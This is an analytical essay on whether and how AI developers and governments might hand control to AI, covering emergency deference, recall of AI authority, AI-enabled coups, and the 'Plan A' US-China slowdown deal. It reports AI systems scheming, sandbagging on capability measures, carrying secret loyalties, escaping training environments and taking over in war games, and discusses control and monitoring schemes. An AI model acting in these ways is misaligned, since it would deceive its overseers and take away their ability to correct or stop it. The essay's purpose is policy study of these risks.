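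People who hold this belief reason that if AI becomes more able than people, it will run companies and governments better, and organisations that give it control will outcompete those that don't. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks organisations are already giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals.

Ball's answer is partly empirical. He argues that if someone who held this belief five or ten years ago had heard what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment and much less human control over society than there is now. So believers have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. This is a fair point about the whole economy, but it offers little reassurance about an emergency inside one company, which can hand its research to AI long before the labour market changes. According to The Straits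 Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September.

Ball also told his audience that if companies run by AI alone start to beat those run by people, this would count against his view, and society might have to abandon many of liberalism's basic principles. This is a large concession, because someone who thinks self-government is a right would say that people keep it even if they lose the competition. Ball plainly detests the idea of giving up human primacy, but he seems to accept that it could become necessary.

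OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* lists principles close to his: human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs, and individuals should keep their autonomy in using AI even when this somewhat reduces security or economic growth. In a race to superintelligence, the loss of security could be enormous, because the case for delegating is that people who insist on control may lose everything.

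Ruxandra Teslo argues from consent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in a world that AI directs, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. And she worries about what people would do, since she has heard no satisfying account of how they would stay useful to one another once machines did the work.

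A doctor may not operate on an adult who refuses, even if the operation is the right choice and the patient would later be grateful. But doctors do operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die before waking. Emergency delegation resembles the second case if the public has no time to answer, and a permanent handover resembles the first. The comparison is awkward for AI companies because the public can be consulted now. A company that foresees the emergency could ask a legislature to authorise delegation beforehand, with limits, as many constitutions do for other emergency powers. Even approval by the US Congress would leave out most of those affected, since about 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States.

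The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the question of consent arises long before any emergency delegation. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) objects that nobody voted to build machines that can replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance. On this view, a vote on emergency delegation would come too late to mean much, because the race would already have removed options that voters might have preferred.

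### What the company leaders said

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies took public positions on whether people should stay in charge. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a *New York Times* conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

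On November 25, Mills (2026) described these remarks in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* as a reaction to a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with discussions there told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it does so safely. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Likewise, they say, if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical.

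Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give people orders, and he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. An old company slide that emerged in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also reported that Amodei had spoken of many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and that, according to a spokesperson, Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

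Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will absurd. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were faster. In his view, Mills had blurred the difference between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they too sell systems that automate more and more work. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

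His distinction accounts for most of those remarks. The passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and people could likewise set the aims of an AI that ran a laboratory. Distributing an economy's resources, which Amodei had offered only as one possibility, is harder to describe as a task, because it means deciding how much each person's wishes count.

The distinction is least clear for AI research. An AI that builds its own successor is completing a task, but it may also be deciding what will govern everyone. Amodei appears to see the problem, since he suggested that this process may need limits. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he repeated Anthropic's position from earlier in the month that it is not safe to let Claude build the next frontier model by itself, without meaningful human oversight and understanding.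 Taken literally, this position rules out the full deference that Greenblatt describes, at least for today's systems.

Connor Williams does not believe the denial. He argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also says that handover is a mainstream view in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has considerable influence at Anthropic. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues more broadly that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too open to giving AI the future. Williams points out that handover is also extremely unpopular with the public. Any chief executive who favoured it would therefore have a reason to deny it.

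Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds that the post matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing he finds to contrary evidence is the slide, which he traces to a 2023 presentation and doubts the company fully approved. He also calls Mills's framing uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI agent already lets it make some decisions.

Mowshowitz has the stronger case about what Amodei has publicly advocated. Statements by Amodei's colleagues are evidence about the company's culture, and they might predict its behaviour better than his own words, but they don't show that he is insincere. The consensus Mills describes also combines a prediction with a recommendation, and an employee could accept the prediction without the recommendation. Bill Gurley has asked founders and regulators to disclose where they stand on giving control to AI, and Parekh supports the request. A useful disclosure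 would name the circumstances in which a company would stop checking its AI's work. So far, the companies' leaders have mostly rejected handing society over to AI, which hardly anyone in the companies proposes to do next year, and have said much less about what they would do with four months left.

### Government as a service

Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* answers the argument from self-determination by treating the state as a service provider. People want it to keep them safe, settle their disputes and otherwise let them live as they like. Few of them take much part in governing now, so they might lose little if an AI did the job far better.

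Parekh describes five versions of AI rule, ranging from a guardian with limited powers to an AI with full discretion, and they differ greatly in how much consent they preserve. In the "Parliament of Angels", every person has an AI representative that votes as they would after thousands of hours of study. He observes that this keeps the people as the principals. In "President Claude", an aligned AI wins an election. In the last, "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

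Teslo is criticising this last version, which she thinks Alexander favours. Her objection is much weaker against the Parliament of Angels, where citizens would arguably have more say than they do now. A President Claude would begin with the voters' consent, and would keep it only if it held another election and left office if it lost.

The comparison with a service provider also gives people a reason to keep a right of recall, since customers get good service partly because they can leave. Suppose, as an invented example, that when people govern themselves, the government is bad for 20 years in every century, while an AI government has some chance of being bad for the whole century and is otherwise never bad. Being able to recall a bad AI government after five years would reduce the number of bad years from 100 to 24, made up of those first five and a fifth of the remaining 95, when people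 govern themselves again.

| Arrangement | Expected bad years if *p* is 30% | AI rule is better than human rule if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| People govern | 20 | – |
| AI governs, no recall | 30 | 20% |
| AI governs, recall works half the time | 18.6 | 32% |
| AI governs, recall always works | 7.2 | 83% |

Someone who cares only about results could therefore accept a rather doubtful AI if recall were certain, but should demand much stronger evidence if it weren't. The example understates the risk of AI rule because it treats a bad AI government as no worse in any given year than a bad human one. A hostile AI might kill people rather than just govern them poorly, and would also be the most likely to resist recall.

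*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for a lasting handover on moral grounds. The pseudonymous blogger, who worked on the essay as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, thinks AI could be wiser and more virtuous than people and could make decisions fast enough for an intelligence explosion. But the blogger wants the handover to go to AI systems that reflect on ethics and change their values in response to good arguments, fearing that AI with fixed values would preserve the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century forever.

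The main example comes from population ethics. Totalists judge a future by the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. The best future for a totalist might contain vast numbers of lives barely worth living, and that future could be worse than nothing on a critical-level view. So a civilisation that settles on the wrong theory might lose nearly everything of value. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a fair compromise among moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and that a future that nobody guided by moral reasoning would have less than a tenth of that. The blogger expects human control to lead to this last kind of future.

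Bentham's Bulldog replies in several ways to the charge that this would disenfranchise people. AI systems may have interests that matter, and denying them political rights might disenfranchise far more minds than there are humans. People could keep control of the resources near Earth while AI directed the rest of space. On several views of politics, the quality of decisions matters more than who takes part in them. The blogger adds that voters already hand power to elected representatives.

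However, the comparison leaves out that voters can dismiss those representatives. Giving AI systems votes would also let anyone who can make a million copies of an AI make a million voters, a problem democracies have never faced. The blogger admits that the tenfold losses are guesses, and they will persuade mainly people who already measure the future by how much value it contains. Someone who thinks a good society is one its members have made for themselves would not accept that measure.

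Bentham's Bulldog is one of the most enthusiastic defenders of handover, but the essay attaches conditions to it. Before a handover, people should have strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming. The systems should have stable preferences, do philosophy better than the best humans, and have a record of good decisions in lesser jobs such as running a company. People should then keep making the high-stakes decisions for a period, mostly in consultation with AI. Most decisions should pass to AI only once it is immensely more capable than people. A project with four months left could meet few of these conditions, and Greenblatt would have it defer to the weakest adequate system. The essay's conditions are therefore reasons not to hand over in an emergency.

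Moral reflection by an AI also conflicts with people's ability to recall it. An AI that revises its values might conclude, perhaps for an excellent reason, that obeying its overseers was wrong. This is partly why Greenblatt prefers a corrigible system and wants people to keep control of long-run decisions.

### Taking the work back

Emergency delegation stays an emergency measure only if people can end it. A right of recall is easy to write into the AI's instructions, but to use it, people must notice that something is wrong, agree to act, get the AI to comply, and then do the work some other way. If each step has an independent 90 percent chance of success, recall works about two times in three.

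Noticing a problem may be the hardest step, since people would learn about the AI's work mostly from the AI itself. In comments that Castro quotes, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that within five to twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science, even without being attacked. During full deference, something similar could happen to a project's leaders within weeks.

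Overseers can agree to act more easily if the AI's mandate expires automatically. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for centuries these dictators gave up power. But Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. A mandate for AI could end after a month unless the overseers voted to renew it, so those who wanted to continue it would have to make their case. But the rival would still be there at the end of the month, and the overseers would face the same argument as before, with less time left and more work that only the AI understood. They might renew the mandate every month without ever deciding to make it permanent.

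Dependence and lost skills would make it harder for people to resume the work. Suppose a project has 1,000 researchers, 3 percent of them leave every month, and nobody replaces them because AI does their jobs. About 830 remain after six months and about 160 after five years, so by this measure a short emergency does little damage. But AI systems working at fifty times human speed would do 25 years of work in those six months. The remaining researchers would still have their skills after so short a break, but they might no longer understand the field, because that depends on how much work the AI has done since they stopped.

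A project could reduce this danger by keeping some researchers working without the new systems, requiring the AI to explain its results to them as it works, and preserving an older, better understood AI that could take over. It could also practise taking back one part of the work for a few days at a time. All of this uses up lead time, so a project is most likely to skip it when the emergency is worst.

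Recalling an AI would also return authority to people without undoing what the AI had done. People could stop an AI that was negotiating for them and still be bound by a treaty it had made. They could not take back a published weapon design or undo an act of sabotage that a rival had already discovered. They might switch off a successor the AI had built, but only if it too complied. A mandate could reserve irreversible actions for people, which would be a sensible limit in diplomacy and war. This limit would be much harder to apply to AI research, because building successors is the main task and may be the least reversible one.

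Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower way of losing control in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that depends on soldiers has a reason not to enrage them. As AI replaces this labour, people lose that influence, and when one institution stops needing them, they find it harder to resist through the others. This can happen without any AI scheming, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent.

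Most of that process takes years, so a six-month emergency would end before the tax base or the culture had changed much. But the competitive pressure behind it operates at once, and is also the reason for delegating. An emergency could also start the slower process if ministries and companies copied the project's arrangements and kept them afterwards.

### Whom the AI would obey

If recall works perfectly and the AI does whatever the people in charge tell it, the danger comes from those people. Parekh expects that, for at least the next decade, power is more likely to be handed to a few humans, namely a handful of AI companies and the governments that regulate them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores the related possibility that AI as capable as people might concentrate the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break. He considers this unlikely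 but serious.

An emergency would bring this about faster. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that anyone who seizes power has needed the help of many others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak the plan or stay at home. The paper identifies three main dangers if AI could do their jobs. A leader could build a workforce of AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everybody. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

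All three apply to a short emergency, which makes this work more relevant here than the work on gradual disempowerment.

| Mechanism | Likely strength in a six-month emergency |
|---|---|
| Governments need workers and taxpayers less | Weak, since the wider economy changes over years |
| AI produces more of the culture | Weak, for the same reason |
| Competition punishes those who keep people in the work | Strong from the first day |
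| AI replaces staff who might refuse an order | Strong inside the project, and in the armed forces if AI commands them |
| Someone has trained a secret loyalty into the AI | Strong, because a hurried project has little time to look for one |
| A small group has the best AI to itself | Strong, because a project in a race keeps its newest systems secret |

Corrigibility helps guard against scheming but can make these dangers worse. A perfectly obedient AI would help its owner take over a country if told to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, to test it for secret loyalties, and to give several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities. But an AI that can refuse an order might also refuse a legitimate order to stop. One possible compromise is to let it decline orders to act but never orders to stop. That rule could also fail,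 because an order to switch off a country's air defences during an attack could be part of a coup.

The voting rule for the overseers could follow the same pattern. Suppose that seven people oversee the AI, and each has a 20 percent chance of being willing to misuse it and a 50 percent chance of noticing in time that something has gone wrong. If these chances are independent, requiring more votes makes misuse less likely but makes it more likely that too few overseers will notice a problem in time to act on it.

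| Votes required | Chance that enough overseers would misuse the AI | Chance that enough notice a problem to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 15% | 77% |
| 4 of 7 | 3% | 50% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 6% |

A single overseer would have a 20 percent chance of misusing the AI and a 50 percent chance of stopping it in time. With seven, the best arrangement requires six votes to widen the AI's powers and only three to stop it, which cuts the chance of misuse to 0.04 percent. But three frightened or bribed overseers could then halt the project's defence. The calculation also depends heavily on the overseers acting independently. If one chief executive chooses all seven from among the company's senior staff, they may share the same loyalties and blind spots, and the chance of misuse could rise most of the way back to 20 percent.

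Overseers from outside the company, such as those from the courts, the legislature and allied governments, would be more independent. But choosing them would mean telling them how capable the project's secret systems were, and settling beforehand the kind of dispute that Anthropic and the Pentagon are still fighting in court. That would take months of negotiation in a calm period. Ball told his Harvard audience that he expects governments to build much of AI governance during a crisis. In a crisis, the overseers would probably be the people already involved.

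## Slowing the race so that no emergency handover is needed

Independent overseers, long trials of an AI's judgement and researchers who can follow its work would all make delegation safer, but a project with a four-month lead has time for almost none of them. Some people therefore want to focus on gaining time. The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its central proposal, Plan A, is a US-China deal that would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and as the least bad plan the group knows of. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

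### The deal

In the scenario, an American president has to choose among five courses at the end of the 2020s.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets the companies race | None |
| C | Regulates AI lightly enough to stay ahead of China | A few months |
| B | Regulates as in Plan C and sabotages Chinese AI | More, if the sabotage works |
| A | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly, with inspections | About ten years |
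| S | Agrees with other countries to shut frontier development down | As long as the agreement lasts |

Plan A starts by controlling advanced AI chips. Only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them, so the two governments would send inspectors to the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, gives the plan's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

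Both countries would then stop training new models for about six months while engineers installed monitoring devices. Existing data centres would keep serving customers, with equipment that prevented large training runs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told 80,000 Hours that the first devices would cost a few billion dollars to develop and make, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Until the devices were ready, governments could send people to check that the chips were cold and switched off, but they would lose the chips' economic output.

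When training resumed, the two governments would forbid rapid intelligence explosions. They would set a ceiling on how capable AI could be and raise it together. Existing companies would still build the models, and each country would regulate its own companies, so there would be no world regulator.

The companies would also have to publish nearly everything that happened in their research data centres, including model designs and training methods. They would keep the models' weights secret and their customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo argues that a few government auditors would be too easy to fool, and that a company visited once a month could misbehave between visits. If the research were public, rival companies would have the skill and the motive to point out danger. They would also gain less from racing to make discoveries that everyone could read. But secret projects could read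 them too, and no government can withdraw an algorithm once it is public. Kokotajlo thinks this is probably the least likely of the plan's major provisions to happen.

### How the plan deals with cheating

A government that hid 1.5 percent of its chips could try to build superintelligence in secret, but according to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. A rough check gives a similar answer. The project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so multiplying computing power by *k* multiplies the speed by about *k*<sup>0.7</sup>. With 1.5 percent of the computing power, an explosion that would have taken one year would take about 19, though published algorithms would shorten this.

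Kokotajlo points out that people who fear hidden projects should also be more afraid of the present race. If a secret cluster of that size could reach superintelligence in two years, then by the same rule the full set of chips could do it in less than six weeks.

An open breach would be harder to handle, because Plan A lets computing power keep growing while holding back software improvements. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. He estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion could be if the deal collapsed.

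| Year of collapse | Computing power compared with 2030 | Duration of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

The plan would let each country destroy the other's new data centres, which its authors call mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would likewise need American codes. The United States would also build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's machines without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo expects the owners would wreck their chips rather than let them be seized, leaving both countries with roughly the computing power they had before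 the deal.

Davidson doubts that either side could detect a breach and act on it within days, and even that might be too late. He worries more that they would choose not to act. Under Plan A, a country that punished a cheat would lose its own data centres in return, so the fear of retaliation that prevents a first strike under nuclear deterrence would instead prevent punishment. The punishing country would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots to stop it from quickly rebuilding, so the two countries would be wrecking most of their physical economies.

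Suppose that, on a scale where 100 is total catastrophe, China would lose 30 if the United States retaliated against its data centres. If destroying the American data centres would remove the danger completely, China should attack only when it thinks the American breach has more than a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. As the economy came to depend more on AI, the loss from retaliation might grow to 60. The United States could then pursue a project that China thought had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and China would still expect to lose more by attacking than by holding back.

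Kokotajlo accepts that governments might hesitate if they thought a rival's project would probably be fine. He argues that they would still be better off than they are today, because they would have had several more years of safety research. They may know more by then, but they might have only two weeks to use that knowledge.

Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a breach, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat believable, but it would also let AI take a step that might lead to war. A plan meant to avoid rushed delegation would therefore depend on delegating one of the gravest military decisions.

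Davidson leans toward a different version of the plan, in which governments first freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. If the plan collapsed, the result would be less explosive because building data centres takes time. Governments could also add chips later, but would be very reluctant to dismantle chips they already had. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. His main reservation is that current methods of supervising AI may not work on new kinds of AI, for example if models stop reasoning in words that people can read. Davidson accepts that this is a serious drawback and isn't sure which version is safer.

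### What the decade is for

The extra time would let people build AI at about the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s and stop there. Kokotajlo thinks such systems could transform the economy while remaining weak enough to control. The systems would run in guarded data centres whose outside connections were too slow to copy the model weights out. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people, and testers would keep attacking the defences.

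At first, people would use the AI systems mainly to make AI more honest. Once they had good reason to trust the results, they would put billions of copies to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment alone in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Greenblatt's rushed project would use AI systems in much the same way, but it would have months rather than years to find out whether they were honest.

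The authors expect the economy to roughly double every year for part of the decade, and only 8 percent of Americans to have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. A public dividend would support everyone else. These changes would greatly speed up the loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Kokotajlo recognises the danger that governments will see citizens as "just mouths to feed". The authors hope that the dividend, open research and better AI advice for voters would preserve people's power. The dividend itself would provide income but not bargaining power, because the state would be paying people it no longer needed.

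Around 2040, once people were very certain that the AI systems were fully aligned, people would give the systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which is the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of wrecking the peace. Presidents and party leaders would still run policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. It could also tell people to wait until 2100 before building superintelligence. This is Alexander's own account, not the project's official position.

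Plan A's last step is a handover, because nobody sets a date for taking the authority back. It would also conflict with Presidents Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Plan A is therefore a way to avoid a hurried handover to poorly understood AI, and someone who objects to any handover would have to reject its last step.

### Why Greenblatt supports both plans

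Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, and he also wrote the case for deferring to AI in a rush. The positions are consistent because Plan A is for governments that are willing to slow down together, while rushed deference is for a company whose government won't.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects projects to defer to AI systems partly because refusing would make them less competitive. A verified deal to slow the race would remove that pressure while it lasted. But it would not make superintelligence controllable, which helps explain why Plan A also ends by giving AI authority.

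In 2025, Greenblatt ranked his plans by how much political support each would need. In the plan for minimal support, a small team inside a company uses limited computing power to prepare for a plausibly safe transfer of the work to AI. According to a summary, he recommended putting most effort into the plans for weak or moderate support, even though he thought the plan requiring the strongest support was much safer.

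Working on the rushed alternative makes sense if Plan A, the safest plan, is unlikely. *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15 percent even if it happens. Suppose the chance of Plan A is 10 percent and the risk without it is 50 percent, which makes the overall risk 46.5 percent. Doubling the chance of Plan A would lower the overall risk to 43 percent, while cutting the risk of the rushed alternative from 50 to 45 percent would lower it to 42 percent. With these invented numbers, a small improvement to the bad plan reduces the risk slightly more than doubling the odds of the good one, though it would be sensible to work on both.

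### Deterrence without a treaty

Rivals might restrain each other even without a signed agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would hold back from trying to dominate the world through AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. According to Longterm Wiki, the possible responses escalate from espionage to physical strikes on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states announce these steps clearly, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

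Plan A's compute destruction is a negotiated version of the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). MAIM needs less trust than Plan A because it relies on threats that states could make without an agreement. But it also gives states much less information about each other, and critics at the research organisations MIRI, RAND and IAPS have questioned whether a state could see what its rival was doing.

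Suppose that in any month there is a 2 percent chance that a rival is starting a dangerous intelligence explosion. A spy agency notices 80 percent of real cases but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless months. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is

0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%.

Three in four alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project. If it waited for certainty, it could miss a dangerous one. Better access to data centres would help it tell the difference, which is the strongest reason to combine deterrence with inspections.

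Even a government with perfect information would have to decide when to act. A nuclear test is a clear event, but AI research can speed up a little each month, and no single month's increase may seem worth a war. A government that sets its threshold low will sabotage ordinary commercial research, but if it waits for a larger increase, the rival may already have AI good enough to defend the country against an attack.

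Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. A government whose data centres fail can't easily tell a limited warning from the start of a larger attack. It might strike back at once, or hide its next project and let AI that reacts faster than people defend it. Even a successful attack would only delay the rival, and the same emergency would return unless somebody used the delay for safety research or negotiation.

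### Pauses and limits proposed by the people in the race

One company or country could also slow down before the others agree to. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a conditional unilateral pause, in which one side stops by itself under stated conditions. For example, a company that promised to stop until its AI passed a safety test might have to stop for years. If it also reserved the right to resume when a rival came within a month of catching up, it would risk much less but might gain very little time.

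How much of its lead a developer would lose by pausing depends partly on how much its rival learns from it. Suppose the rival is four months behind and half its progress comes from copying. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about eight months to catch up rather than four, and longer as it ran out of things to copy. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese developers rely heavily on American ideas, so slowing American progress may be the most effective way to slow China's.

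He now wishes *AI 2040* had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. China might take the offer more seriously if the United States had already given something up. He suggests, for example, that companies be allowed to use no more than 20 percent of their computing power for research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. Officials could enforce it with little technical expertise, because they would only have to check roughly what the data centres were doing.

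Many people inside the AI companies want the government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that staff including senior executives signed a statement in July called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

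Company leaders went further in September, when Dario Amodei put forward a slowdown plan. *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, by Mink, describes an essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argued that alignment and monitoring were not good enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI has also said that safety should come first if it can't meet certain safety standards without slowing capability growth.

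On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humanity lose control over its future.

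They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words or word fragments, let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next at position *i*. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and unlike an exam, it doesn't run out of hard questions. But it is an incomplete guide to danger. Two models with the same perplexity can have very different abilities if one has had more training on practical tasks, has better tools or gets longer to think. A company could therefore build a much more capable research system without crossing the limit. A scheming model might also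 predict badly on purpose.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Plan A tries to answer all these questions. OpenAI seems willing to accept some delay. Constantin reports that the company says it suspended work on its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of its training environment. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that chief executives would refuse to drop out of the race. A pause after one alarming incident doesn't refute this assumption, but it suggests that executives' willingness to stop can change quickly.

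### Whether governments would agree, and for how long

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader questions the plan's assumption that by about 2028 politicians will believe in a race to superintelligence and treat AI policy as inseparable from rivalry with China. The commenter thinks most politicians see the two as separate subjects, and that they might respond to public anger more simply, such as by having the government take over the AI companies. A government that did this could still sign a treaty, but it would also own the systems it was supposed to restrain.

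Kokotajlo answers that what is politically possible can change very fast. He points to the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI regulation to ordering a halt to deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could get around its safeguards. He also says that in the project's war games, of which it has run about a hundred, players representing the United States and China quite often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually only after an AI had escaped, when it was too late. In one game, AI systems from several companies warned that they could not align the next generation, and the players running the companies told them to go faster. Greenblatt fears that real executives would respond the same way.

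In roughly ten games, the players started with an informal agreement to attempt something like Plan A. These games went much better on average, though some still ended badly. In about two of them, governments restricted computing power without opening up the research, and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. The results of war games depend heavily on the players and the rules, and in these games the person playing the AI decided whether it was aligned, so they are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail than for estimating how often it would.

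Chip smuggling could stop a deal even if both governments wanted one. China can't prove that it has declared all its chips if it doesn't know where the smuggled ones are, and the United States would have good reason to suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

The authors worry most that the deal would work as intended and regulators would then approve a dangerous AI. They think this is most likely in the early years, when regulators have little experience. Their second-greatest worry is that the deal would collapse, perhaps because of something unrelated such as a war over Taiwan. Alexander notes that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Small differences in the yearly risk of collapse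 make a large difference over time.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 0.5% |

This is the main reason the authors prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown. They think governments should use a temporary deal to solve alignment, rather than rely on it to last. Kokotajlo says he might switch to a shutdown if he became convinced that such deals could hold for decades.

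*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a stricter deal. A coalition led by the United States and China would track chips, limit the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model, and ban research that advances toward superintelligence. People could keep using current AI that was safe. This strictness would spare regulators from having to judge whether each new system was safe, the step Plan A considers most likely to fail. But a ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, since a few people can develop an idea without a data centre. The world might also reach the end of the treaty knowing little more about how to align advanced AI than it did at the start.

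In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz observes that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even more unlikely. This is a fair defence of writing about an improbable deal, but it doesn't help a company that has to decide what to do if the deal fails.

### Is not building superintelligence the only alternative?

Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is worse, except not building superintelligence. Plan A lends him some support, because even its ten-year delay, designed as carefully as possible, ends with AI having authority over nuclear weapons.

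Altman and Brockman's limits are not an obvious counterexample. If developers kept AI below superintelligence, they would be choosing Mowshowitz's alternative. If they let it go well above that level, people would have to depend on other AI systems to monitor it, which Greenblatt would call deference to the monitors.

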